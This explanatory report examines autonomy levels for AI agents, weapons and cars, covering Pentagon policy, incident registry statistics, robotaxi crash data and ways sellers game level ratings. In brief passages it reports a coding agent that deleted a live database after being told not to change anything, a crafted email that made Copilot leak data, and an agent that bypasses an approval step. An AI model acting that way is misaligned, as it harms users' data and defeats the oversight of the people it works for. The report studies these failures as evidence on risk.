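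### The directive in late 2026

The 2023 text may soon be replaced. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, and the 2023 edition is the latest whose contents are publicly known.

A week after the order, Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how it would prevent a hurried rewrite from weakening the safeguards. Gallego (2026) was particularly concerned about any change that shortened testing or limited how far commanders and operators could use their own judgement. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also reports a worry that an adversary could trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident so that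 the host country would expel US forces.

Congress may also write some of the policy into law. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft of the annual defence bill that would legally require the review process and create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's draft is less specific and leaves more to the Pentagon. Neither draft was certain to pass when Liang was writing in the summer.

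### How much human judgment is appropriate

The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Critics have complained for years that it doesn't define "appropriate". Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal problems of autonomous weapons.

It is also unclear when people have to exercise their judgment. One researcher told Small Wars Journal that some people think designers can build the necessary checks into the weapon. In that case, people might exercise that judgment in an office years before an attack. By the same reasoning, a manager who set the council's approval threshold last spring could claim to have exercised judgment over every payment since.

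The US government has defended the wording as deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, it argued that no fixed amount of human judgment suits every situation. A crew defending a ship from missiles has seconds to decide, while officers planning to bomb a building may have days. Breaking Defense reported that when the Pentagon released the 2023 revision, it also stressed that the directive sets requirements for weapons and doesn't ban any particular one.

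The case for flexibility is sound, but it doesn't explain how a reviewer could tell that a weapon allows too little judgment. The Senate draft partly addresses this with requirements that testers can check. According to Liang, it would require that operators be able to supervise the weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. Even if a weapon meets these requirements, its operator may not have enough time and information to know that they should stop an attack.

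Outsiders also can't see how officials interpret the phrase. DefenseScoop found the Pentagon "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the review to specific weapons. Some secrecy is reasonable, but the public can't tell whether the reviews have ever blocked a weapon.

### Software that recommends targets

The directive covers weapons, and a program that recommends targets may not count as a weapon. If an officer reads the program's list, picks a building and sends an aircraft, a person has selected the target. The aircraft and its missile are then at most semi-autonomous, and the directive does not require senior review of the program, even if the officer would never have considered that building without it.

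The 2026 war with Iran drew attention to this gap. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that the Pentagon used many AI decision-support systems to plan strikes. He said planners once asked such software for a way to destroy something, but now they also ask it to choose the means of attack and work out the steps.

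The directive's categories hardly depend on how much of this work the software does. An officer who gets one recommendation a day and an officer who gets hundreds both "select" the target. The second has much less time to check each recommendation, and people often trust a machine's advice too readily.

The House draft would close part of this gap by extending the directive to AI that helps plan operations, develop targets or recommend attacks. Clark told Air & Space Forces Magazine that this would be a "big change". He said that many planners with different expertise traditionally work on an operation and check one another. AI may consider the same factors, but it is almost impossible to tell how it reached its answer. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain of software behind an attack as a weapon system.

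The Pentagon has a reasonable counterargument that a broad rule could cover half the software in a headquarters, including maps and weather forecasts. The House draft tries to avoid this by covering only systems that "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force, though "support" could still include a map. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has been more concerned about delay, arguing in a January speech quoted by NPR that the risks of "moving too slowly outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment."

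### A grade and a trigger

An autonomy level grades a system, but the buyer still has to decide what to do about the grade. The directive's categories determine what officials must do. If a weapon can attack a target that no operator selected, officials must review it unless an exemption applies, and they don't have to agree first on whether its autonomy level is 6 or 7.

A similar rule for the council might require a review of any agent that can send money or change bank details without a person's approval. The invoice agent would need a review because it pays small bills without approval, even though a clerk approves the large ones. The council's IT officer and an outside auditor would probably both reach that conclusion from a list of permissions and approval steps, without asking the seller for an autonomy level.

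Such a rule wouldn't cover every important change. When the manager raises the approval threshold from $10,000 to $50,000, the agent stays in the same category because it was already paying some bills alone. The 2023 directive addresses a similar problem by requiring a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, targets or surroundings change substantially. The council would have to include threshold changes in its own list of changes that require another review.

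A category is also a crude measure of danger. An agent that can spend $200 a month would get the same review as one that can spend $2 million. An agent that only recommends payments would get no review, though it could lose just as much money as one that pays the bills itself if the clerk approved whatever it recommended. The council could reduce this problem by setting a minimum sum for review and counting recommendations above it as payments.

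## Whether a level predicts harm

Autonomy levels leave out the money at stake, so a buyer needs some way to bring it back in. A simple formula does this:

Expected yearly loss = N × p × (1 − d) × L

N is the number of actions the agent takes in a year, and p is the chance that a given action is wrong. d is the chance that a person or a software check stops a wrong action in time. L is the average loss from a wrong action that is not stopped in time.

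An autonomy level mainly gives information about d. A clerk who has to approve a payment, for example, might notice a mistake. The level gives almost no information about the other three quantities. N depends on how much work the buyer has, p on the agent's capability, and L on what the agent can access and whether anyone can undo the damage.

### Two invented agents

Suppose the council's post room runs an unsupervised agent that reads scanned letters and forwards each one to a department. It handles 100,000 letters a year and misdirects 1% of them, and each mistake costs about $2 of somebody's time.

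Suppose the council also runs the invoice agent, but has a clerk approve every payment, which is stricter than it first planned. The agent makes 5,000 payments a year and gets 0.5% of them wrong. The clerk stops 80% of the errors, and each error that gets through costs $10,000.

| | Letter-sorting agent | Invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Supervision | None | A clerk approves every payment |
| Actions per year (N) | 100,000 | 5,000 |
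| Chance of an error (p) | 1% | 0.5% |
| Errors per year | 1,000 | 25 |
| Share of errors stopped (d) | 0% | 80% |
| Errors that get through | 1,000 | 5 |
| Average loss (L) | $2 | $10,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $2,000 | $50,000 |

The unattended agent makes 40 times as many errors, but its errors cost the council one twenty-fifth as much. The clerk would have to stop 99.2% of wrong payments to reduce the invoice agent's loss to $2,000. Different numbers could reverse the result. For example, if some of the letters were court papers with deadlines, the average loss could be far more than $2.

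The level matters more when the job stays the same. Without the clerk, the invoice agent would lose $250,000 a year, five times as much. So a level may help the council choose between two ways of running one agent, but it is a poor guide to choosing between agents that do different work. Even for a single agent, the level shows only that an approval step exists. Approval steps can fail, and the level doesn't show whether d is 80% or 8%.

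The formula gives an average, so it doesn't distinguish a council that loses nothing for nine years and $500,000 in the tenth from one that loses $50,000 every year. The quantities can also affect one another. Removing the clerk might let the agent handle more invoices, which raises N, and a clerk probably looks harder at a $90,000 payment than at a $900 one, which links d to L. Staff who pay invoices by hand also make mistakes, so the harm the agent adds is its loss minus theirs.

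### The Agent Incident Registry

Nobody has published real values of all four quantities for a set of agents at different levels. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the nearest thing, a catalogue of failures containing 487 events that became public between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Kumar, HN and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories and court records, found 602 candidates, and merged 115 duplicates. Each event had to have a retrievable source and a quotation establishing what happened.

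The catalogue separates realized harm from demonstrations. In July 2025, a coding agent on the platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after being told repeatedly not to change anything. This is realized harm because somebody lost data. A month earlier, researchers had shown that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data without the user clicking on it. Kumar and colleagues counted this as a demonstration because nobody had documented harm to a customer.

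The main population is the 336 records in which a generative AI system itself acted. It excludes cases where somebody attacked the AI, where a person acted on the AI's output, or where the machine had no generative AI, as with some robots. Of the 336 records, 81 (24%) involved realized harm.

Kumar and colleagues also gave each record one of four autonomy labels. They labeled the Copilot case "assistant" because the agent was responding to a user's request. In an "approval-gated" case, the agent needs explicit confirmation before it takes a consequential action. Replit's agent was "semi-autonomous" because it issued several damaging commands without approval but was working on a task a user had given it. A bot that monitored social media and published its own replies without human review was "fully autonomous".

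The table shows how many records in each group involved realized harm, according to how the event became public.

| How the event became public | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 2 of 3 | 1 of 1 | 24 of 35 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 4 of 4 | 1 of 1 | 16 of 17 | 13 of 16 |
| Researcher or vendor disclosed a flaw | 1 of 57 | 0 of 13 | 0 of 74 | 1 of 20 |
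| Research demonstration | 0 of 19 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 43 | 1 of 6 |
| All records | 7 of 83 (8%) | 2 of 25 (8%) | 40 of 169 (24%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

The share of records involving harm rises steeply with autonomy (bottom row), but this seems to be mostly because the more autonomous groups have a larger proportion of their records in the first two rows. Records in those rows nearly always involve harm (78 of 94), while records in the next two almost never do (3 of 242). The first two rows supply 8% of the assistant records, 8% of the approval-gated ones, 31% of the semi-autonomous ones and 56% of the fully autonomous ones, and these percentages are almost the same as each group's harm share.

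Autonomy is confounded with how problems become public, so the raw shares can't separate the two. Security researchers probably spend much of their time looking for flaws in popular assistants, and they report many that nobody has exploited. When a bot posts something appalling in public, people notice without having to look for it.

### After adjusting for how events came to light

Kumar and colleagues also calculated what the harm shares would be if every autonomy group had the same mix of events. Using all 487 records, they took the harm share for each kind of event within each group, then weighted those shares by the mix in the full catalogue, which has 110 attacks in real use, 92 failures with no attacker, 199 disclosed flaws and 86 demonstrations.

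| | Assistant | Approval-gated | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main population, unadjusted | 8% | 8% | 24% | 54% |
| Full catalogue, standardized | 42% | 41% | 34% | 45% |

The steep rise disappears, and semi-autonomous systems now have the lowest share. The two rows cover different populations, because the full catalogue includes the robots, vehicles and other cases that the main population leaves out. The 41% for approval-gated systems is also fragile, because it depends on three records from the first two kinds of event. If one of them had been a near miss, the figure would have dropped by at least nine points.

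Autonomy could still make a difference despite the standardized figures. If autonomous agents do more damage, more of their records will come from real use and fewer from laboratories. Adjusting for the kind of event would then remove part of the effect a buyer wants to know about. Kumar and colleagues say their breakdown by type of disclosure isn't a causal adjustment.

### Why 54% isn't a failure rate

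A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of times something could have failed. The registry has only failures, near misses and demonstrations. If a fully autonomous agent sorted a million letters last year without trouble, it isn't in the registry. An approval step that stopped a bad payment is usually missing too, because people seldom report safeguards that work. The 54% therefore means that about half of the published events in one group involved harm, not that half of fully autonomous agents, or half of their actions, cause harm. The standardized 45% has the same problem, because reweighting the published events can't add the unpublished ones.

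The totals also depend heavily on who publishes. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records in the main population. Without that site, the overall harm share rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources, it rises to 40%. Each event or campaign gets one record, whether it had one victim or thousands.

The registry doesn't include the formula's N. It has little information about d, because the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard worked. It also lacks L, because Kumar and colleagues found too little information to analyse financial losses or reversibility and couldn't establish the agent's tool access for any record.

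The autonomy label also describes what the agent did in the event, not the level at which the company sold it. Suppose an agent advertised as approval-gated bypasses the approval step and deletes a database. The registry would probably list it as semi-autonomous. That makes sense for studying how agents fail, but a buyer knows only the advertised level. One curator settled the initial labels, and a second person reviewed them all with the existing labels in view, so there is no measure of whether independent raters would agree.

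Kumar and colleagues declare a conflict of interest in collecting and coding the records, because their employer sells products for securing agents. Their employer benefits if agents look dangerous. But Kumar and colleagues argue against the most alarming reading of their own numbers, so the conflict is a bigger worry for their choice of events than for their interpretation.

The registry is more useful as a list of things that go wrong. Of its 92 failures with no attacker, 87 harmed someone. By contrast, InjecAgent, a well-known security test for agents, has 1,054 cases, all involving an attacker who plants instructions in something the agent reads, so an invoice agent could pass every case and still pay the same bill twice.

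### Driverless taxis

Evidence about cars is better because researchers often know how many miles the cars have driven. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's Level 4 taxis with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. They work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by US car insurers. Between 2021 and 2024, the taxis covered about 50 million miles with nobody driving, while people drove about 222 billion miles in the same areas. Per mile, the taxis had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police.

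That result comes from 64 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 200 over the same distance. Waymo's taxis crashed 76% less often than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% less often in Los Angeles and 35% less often in San Francisco. In Austin, where Waymo had only just started, they crashed 4% more often, but the sample was small.

The hardest part was deciding what counts as a crash. For most of the study period, companies had to report even a car scraping its underside on the way into a car park. Teoh and colleagues read the reports and judged that a reasonable person would likely have called the police for only 22% of 736 crashes across all the companies. Others might judge the reports differently. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), around half of all human crashes go unreported, so the human rate is probably too low, which would bias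 the comparison against Waymo.

A more serious limitation is that the result covers only Waymo, not Level 4 cars in general. The same reports included 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, another robotaxi company, and 10 involving Zoox. Companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo volunteers its mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates for the others. Some Level 4 cars could crash much more often than Waymo's and still be Level 4, because J3016 assigns levels by design intent.

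Waymo publishes newer figures, covering 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death. The figures come from the seller, but Waymo builds them from public crash reports and lets researchers download the list. It also adjusts the human rate for the parts of each city where its taxis drive most. An earlier journal article on the taxis' first 56.7 million miles, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), sorts the crashes into eleven types.

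How safe a self-driving car looks depends heavily on which human drivers it is compared with. In Waymo's data, human drivers have 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A company that tested in Phoenix but compared its crash rate with San Francisco's could look more than three times as safe as it really was. The average for human drivers also includes people who are drunk or half asleep, so it is easier to beat than the average for sober drivers in new cars would be.

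*IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* (Washington, 2026) reports that NAMIC, a trade association for insurers, still wants credible data on the frequency, severity and causes of losses and on repair costs before insurers price automated miles differently. Insurers therefore need the size of a loss (L) as well as its probability (p). Driverless cars carry expensive sensors that a minor bump can break, so they could have fewer crashes but a higher repair bill for each one.

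### Cars that still need a driver

Partial automation, or Level 2, is much more common, and the evidence for it is weaker. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, studied police-reported crashes in 17 US states involving Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. The study compared cars with a Level 2 system to cars of the same make without one, using mileage estimated from odometer readings.

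The Nissan results are weak evidence that Level 2 prevents crashes. On motorways and similar roads, Rogues with automatic emergency braking had about half as many rear-end crashes per mile as Rogues without it, and Rogues that also had the Level 2 system had 26% fewer than those with emergency braking alone. But the extra reduction was larger, at 43%, on slow local roads, where drivers would rarely use the system. The system can't prevent crashes while it is off, so something else about those cars or their owners was probably responsible.

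The Rogues with Level 2 had far fewer crashes from drifting out of their lane at night, but better headlights may be part of the reason. IIHS (2024) found from Nissan's marketing materials that these cars were more likely to have them. Among the BMWs, Level 2 made no statistically significant difference to lane-drift crashes at night. Insurance claims also showed savings from emergency braking but no clear extra saving from Level 2.

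Cicchino concludes that there is no convincing evidence that partial automation (Level 2) prevents crashes, but the study doesn't show that it is dangerous either. Cicchino couldn't tell whether the system was on during a crash, and both companies have since replaced the systems studied.

The feature that clearly helped was emergency braking, which has no effect on a car's SAE level.

The newest large set of figures comes from Tesla, which sells the system being measured. *Article 39*, its dashboard of evidence for European regulators, covers about 1.9 billion miles that North American customers drove with Full Self-Driving (Supervised) from January to October 2025. Despite its name, Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system. Tesla compares these miles with miles that people drove themselves in Teslas, with safety features such as emergency braking available.

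| Type of road | Miles with the system on | Major collisions per million miles, system on | Major collisions per million miles, manual driving | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 1,206 million | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 201 million | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 423 million | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local | 82 million | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

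Splitting the figures by road type matters because highways, which have the fewest collisions per mile, make up 63% of the miles with the system on but only 46% of the manual miles. The system's collision rate is 61% lower than the manual rate if we ignore road type, but about 48% lower if we give both groups the manual drivers' mix of roads.

Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or driving complexity. If people switch the system off in heavy rain, those dangerous miles count as manual driving. The rate also describes a driver and a system working together, as *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) points out, so it can't show how well the software would drive alone.

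Tesla's better-known claims are weaker evidence than this table. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* cites a chart showing about 5.1 million miles per major collision for the system and about 0.7 million for a US benchmark, a sevenfold difference. Tesla's leaders have claimed a difference of up to tenfold. In a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026), researchers object that Tesla compared its own airbag crashes with a national rate that included much milder ones. The average American car is also much older than the average Tesla. Compared with other Teslas on similar roads, the system's advantage is closer to twofold.

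Crash counts that ignore miles driven are an even worse measure of risk. Most reported Level 2 crashes involve Teslas, but *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) attributes this more to the size of Tesla's fleet than to a higher risk per mile. The counts may also be incomplete. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in which Fords hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, killing three people. Investigators recorded no braking by the driver or the system in either crash. They also found that manufacturers can be slow to learn of such crashes and differ in how they report them, so the federal data is "likely not comprehensive".

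### Whether risk rises steadily with the level

The driving evidence doesn't show that harm rises steadily with the level of autonomy. Waymo, at Level 4, has the best safety results, while the older Level 2 systems made no clear difference to safety. Level 3 cars are very rare and Level 5 cars don't exist, so there is little or no data for those levels.

The evidence doesn't show that harm falls steadily as the level rises, either. Waymo compares its driving with that of everyone who drives in a city, Cicchino compares Nissans and BMWs with other Nissans and BMWs, and Tesla compares Teslas with other Teslas. The three also count different kinds of crash. Because of these differences, nobody can rank the levels by comparing their percentages.

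Companies also don't choose levels at random. A cautious company removes the driver only when it believes the car can cope, so driverless cars on public roads may be safe because of that caution rather than because they are driverless. Similarly, a careful council might let its letter-sorting agent run unattended but keep a clerk on the invoices. If every buyer did this, unattended agents would have the smallest losses, even if removing the clerk always increased losses. A careless buyer might produce the opposite pattern by leaving every agent unattended. Anthropic's finding that risk and autonomy scores can diverge widely is consistent with buyers making both kinds of choice, but doesn't prove that they do.

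My best reading of the evidence would be too strong if it were a single curve for all agents.

Removing a person probably raises losses if that person catches many serious errors, but hardly changes them if the person catches few errors or only minor ones.

### Data that would settle the question

The most direct test would compare the same agent at two levels, with the same permissions and the same kind of work. The council could randomly send half of its invoices through the clerk and let the agent handle the rest alone. To have a good chance of detecting the clerk's effect at the error rates in the invented example, it would need about 3,000 payments in each group, which is more than a year's worth of invoices.

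The council could avoid losing money by holding every payment for a day and having an auditor check both groups before the bank released anything. A clerk who knows about the auditor may behave differently, so ideally the clerk wouldn't know.

Even a good test at one council would leave considerable uncertainty. Suppose the agent makes 25 errors in a year and the clerk catches 20. The council's best estimate of d is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 61% to 91%. If each missed error costs $10,000, the expected yearly loss could be anywhere from about $22,000 to $98,000. Severity is even harder to measure, because most councils would never have a $2 million payment diverted, but one such loss could exceed the losses from a decade of small mistakes.

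Researchers would therefore have to pool records from many buyers. Each record would need the agent's level and permissions, the number of actions it took, the errors people caught and missed, and the money lost after any recovery. Much of this data already exists, but in separate places. Sellers can count actions from their logs, as Anthropic's study of nearly a million tool calls shows, but they often can't see how much money was lost or recovered. Each buyer has that information, but only for its own few cases.

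In IIHS's *On vehicle automation federal regulators have some catching up to do*, a researcher describes urging the US regulator in 2017 to keep a database of vehicles with partial automation, which researchers could link to crash reports and insurance claims. A register of deployed agents could be linked to claims for fraud and payment errors in the same way. The register would need to include the number of actions each agent took, even for agents that never caused a claim. Sellers may be reluctant to publish that number, as most robotaxi companies are to publish their miles.

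## How sellers and buyers can game a level

The seller of the council's invoice agent has reasons to advertise a high autonomy level but put a lower one on a risk form. The high level suggests an advanced product that will clear the finance department's backlog with little staff time. On a risk form, though, a high level can be expensive, because under ARC, the framework that ties levels to safeguards, moving an agent from level 4 to level 5 can add third-party validation. If courts adopted interface's proposal on liability, a high level would also shift some of the cost of mistakes from the council to the seller.

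The council's own staff can gain from a low level too. The finance manager who asked for the agent wants it running soon, and a low level makes it easier to get IT and legal staff to approve the project.

A seller can often truthfully quote either of two levels for the same agent. HubSpot's Breeze agents, for example, have a lower level during design than when an event triggers them, so a salesperson and a compliance officer could quote different levels and both be correct.

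### Ways to lower a level

The easiest way for a seller to lower an agent's level is to add an approval button. Suppose the agent pays every bill unattended, which puts it at level 5 in the user-role scheme. The seller adds a morning screen that lists the day's 20 invoices above a single "approve all" button. The agent arguably drops to level 4 because the user can now approve consequential actions, even though the user may only click once a day.

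A seller can also get a level for one configuration and ship another. It might send a certifier a version with approvals switched on, then deliver the product with them off by default. The certificate wouldn't cover the delivered version, but the council would have to compare the settings to find out. A buyer can also change the settings after a review. The finance manager can take the agent through internal review with a $10,000 approval threshold and, a month later, raise it to $50,000.

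The seller could also split the product into three agents, one that reads invoices, one that matches them to orders and one that pays. Each has a narrow job and waits for a request from another, so each looks less autonomous than the original product, although together they make the same payments. Under the user-role scheme, the payment agent's "approver" could even be one of the other agents. ExxonMobil's practice of rating the whole system would prevent this if the reviewer knows that the parts belong together.

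Finally, the seller can cite its design intent. "Designed for supervised use" describes the seller's plans, so records of customers leaving the agent unsupervised don't disprove it. Companies that test and sell cars have made versions of this argument for a decade.

### Uber's cars in San Francisco

In December 2016, Uber began a pilot of self-driving Volvos in San Francisco without the state permit for testing autonomous vehicles. California defined an autonomous vehicle as one that can drive without a person actively controlling or monitoring it, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber vs. California*. Uber argued that its cars did not meet this definition because they needed an operator in the driver's seat, as KQED's *Uber to State* reported.

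In a letter dated 14 December, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) told Uber to stop its self-driving pilot. Uber refused, comparing its technology to systems already in some ordinary cars (Reed, 2016, *State forces Uber to stop testing self-driving vehicles*). On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, saying it had issued them improperly because the cars weren't marked as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). Uber ended the pilot and moved the cars to Arizona (Auto Rental News, 2016, *Uber Ends Self-Driving Pilot in San Francisco*).

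The definition depends on what the car can do, though its wording gave Uber's reading some basis, since a car with a watchful operator is being monitored. Nearly every prototype has such an operator, so on Uber's reading a company could test almost any self-driving car without a permit. J3016 avoids this problem by giving a prototype the level its designers are aiming for. Design intent would have counted against Uber, whose spokesperson called the vehicles "our self-driving cars" even as the company was withdrawing.

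The dispute ended because the DMV also had power over registrations, which it could use without winning the argument about the word "autonomous". A council that relied only on a definition in its contract would have no similar power.

### Level 2 for the regulator

Tesla had more success with its city-driving software. When the DMV asked whether the test version needed a permit, Tesla lawyer Eric Williams replied that it "continues to firmly root the vehicle in SAE Level 2 capability" and wasn't autonomous under the state's definition. Zeus News' *Tesla Admits Current ‘Full Self-Driving Beta’ Will Always Be a Level 2* quotes the statement. According to The Deep Dive, Williams added in a December 2020 letter that the final release would stay at Level 2, because Tesla didn't expect changes that would make the system responsible for the entire driving task.

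The classification spared Tesla onerous reporting. If California had deemed the cars autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those that happened under manual control. Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022) explains that the state publishes such reports, along with data on system disengagements. By January 2022 the DMV was reconsidering whether its rules for autonomous vehicles should apply to the cars.

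Tesla had a good case under J3016 if it had designed the software for a driver who supervises all the time. But according to the California DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025), from May 2021 Tesla's marketing described a system designed to make short and long trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". If that describes what Tesla intended the system to do, the system is at least Level 3. Tesla could reply that it was describing a later version, but customers had no way to tell which version the words "designed to" referred to.

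The council can protect itself from this by asking the seller for everything it has told regulators, certifiers and insurers about the agent's autonomy, and comparing those statements with the brochure.

### "Level 2+"

Some companies avoid choosing between a high number and a low one by advertising "Level 2+", which J3016 doesn't allow. The Next Web (2021) quotes Liza Dixon, a researcher on human-machine interaction, who pointed out that it could mean Level 2 and higher, an advanced Level 2, or "Level 2 too". The plus sign makes the feature sound better than a rival's. Because the label still says Level 2, the driver remains responsible for safety, and the feature may avoid stricter rules.

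Philip Koopman thinks lawmakers should define "Level 2+", since companies will use the term anyway. In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), he proposes that it cover any Level 2 feature that can also turn at an intersection or take a motorway ramp. Lawmakers would then regulate Level 2+ together with Level 3, because drivers stop paying attention when a car does almost all the driving, whatever the manufacturer calls the feature.

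This kind of definition is much better than one based on intent, because an inspector can check it by driving to a junction. A carmaker could make the feature switch off at every junction to keep it at plain Level 2. That might be fine, since the driver would have to do some of the driving. But it might also produce a car that hands over control at the most difficult moments because of where the legal boundary is.

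### Fuel economy just above the line

There is good evidence that carmakers adjust products to fit a cut-off. The US Gas Guzzler Tax is zero for a car rated at 22.5 miles per gallon or more and $1,000 for one rated slightly lower, with further steps up to $7,700. Economists call a jump like this a notch. Raising a car's rating from 22.4 to 22.5 saves the manufacturer $1,000 per car, although it saves only about two and a half gallons of fuel over 12,000 miles.

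Sallee and Slemrod (2012), in *Car notches*, examined how carmakers responded to notches in this tax and in the fuel economy labels that every new car must carry. The labels have notches because they show whole numbers, so a car just above the rounding point looks a full mile per gallon better than one just below it. If carmakers ignored the notches, about as many cars should fall slightly below each one as slightly above. Sallee and Slemrod found that carmakers instead manipulated the ratings precisely, so that cars just qualified for the better treatment.

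The labels are the closer parallel to autonomy levels, because a better label doesn't reduce anyone's tax. Carmakers responded to a number whose only benefit was that it looked better to buyers.

An agent's autonomy level may be even easier to adjust than a car's fuel economy. Fuel economy is measured, and raising it usually takes some engineering, whereas a programmer might add an "approve all" screen in a day. But few legal duties depend on an agent's level yet, so sellers have less to gain, and nobody has measured whether agents cluster below a cut-off. If a government ever attached duties to level 5, researchers could look for a sudden increase in new level 4 products whose customers rarely use the approval steps to reject anything. That would be strong evidence that sellers were designing products to avoid the duties.

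A buyer can weaken the incentive to game a level by increasing safeguards gradually. For example, the council might require more testing as the yearly sum that an agent can pay without approval rises. A seller who moved slightly below any given figure would then avoid very little testing. Adding a button wouldn't help the seller much under ARC, because full authority to move money puts an agent in the high-risk tier at any level.

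### Agent washing

In most known cases of exaggeration about AI agents, sellers claim more autonomy than their products have. One example is "agent washing", which means relabelling chatbots, assistants or ordinary automation as agents. The research firm Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling AI agents were genuine, according to Cyprus Mail's *Over 40 per cent of agentic AI projects will be scrapped* (2025). The exact figure deserves little weight, because it depends on what Gartner counts as an agent.

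Gartner (2026) gives buyers a narrower and more useful warning about supply chain planning software. To be fully autonomous, the software would have to generate plans, pick the best one and carry it out without human intervention. Most current products can't do all of this, and Gartner considers any seller that promises it before 2027 to be overstating what is possible. The council could break "autonomous invoice processing" into steps in the same way and ask which ones still need a person.

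US authorities have also brought cases over exaggerated automation. *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator, contains findings that Presto neither admitted nor denied. The other three cases in the table are allegations: an indictment over the shopping app Nate (Morris, 2025) and cases brought by the FTC, the main US consumer protection agency, against Air AI (FTC, 2025) and Growth Cave (DLA Piper, *FTC resolves another case involving “AI-washing”*, 2026).

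| Company | Claim | What the authorities say | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presto (drive-through orders) | The product eliminated human order taking | Workers abroad processed the vast majority of orders | Settled findings, January 2025 |
| Nate (online shopping) | AI completed purchases | Contractors completed them, and automation was "effectively zero percent" | Fraud charges, reported April 2025 |
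| Growth Cave (online courses) | Software would "automate nearly 100% of the process" | Users uploaded advertisements, set appointments and entered messages by hand | FTC allegations, resolved January 2026 |
| Air AI (customer calls) | The product could replace human customer service staff | The company misrepresented its services, likely earnings and refunds | FTC allegations, settled March 2026 |

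Presto's case is the most instructive because the misleading claim was a statistic. The company reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but for the units running its own technology, it counted only interventions by restaurant staff. Off-site workers in countries such as the Philippines and India entered every order in the original version of that technology, and about 70% of orders in a more advanced version that Presto began testing in June 2023. According to the SEC, one executive had warned colleagues that Presto was quoting high accuracy to investors "without disclosing AI is doing NONE of the work".

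A restaurant manager would have seen a machine that ran by itself and might have put it at level 5. The council could make the same mistake if its seller didn't disclose that employees read the difficult invoices. Their work might make the agent more accurate, but the council would be sending suppliers' bank details to people it didn't know about, and the error rate could change when the seller replaced them with software.

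These cases give buyers some leverage, though not much chance of a refund. The Air AI settlement included an $18 million judgment, but the FTC agreed to suspend most of it because the company and its operators couldn't pay. The operators have to pay $50,000. The complaint alleged that some individual customers had lost as much as $250,000.

The charges against Air AI were also mostly about earnings and refunds. The FTC accused the company of misrepresenting the "central characteristics" of its services too, which could include autonomy, but the settlement doesn't establish how much human help a seller may leave out of an advertisement. In the Growth Cave case, the provision that DLA Piper quotes bars false claims that AI will make a product more profitable, effective or efficient, but contains nothing about how much work the user has to do.

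### Laws against misleading names

California's case against Tesla was specifically about names that suggest autonomy. The DMV filed accusations in November 2023, and an administrative law judge heard the case in July 2025. The judge concluded that "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading and violated state law, and the DMV adopted those findings on 16 December 2025. According to Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), the ruling described Tesla's names as part of a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers".

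The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The DMV permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with the name "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension took effect. Tesla had already changed the other name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then stopped using "Autopilot" in its Californian marketing and avoided both suspensions, as the California DMV announced on 17 February in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026).

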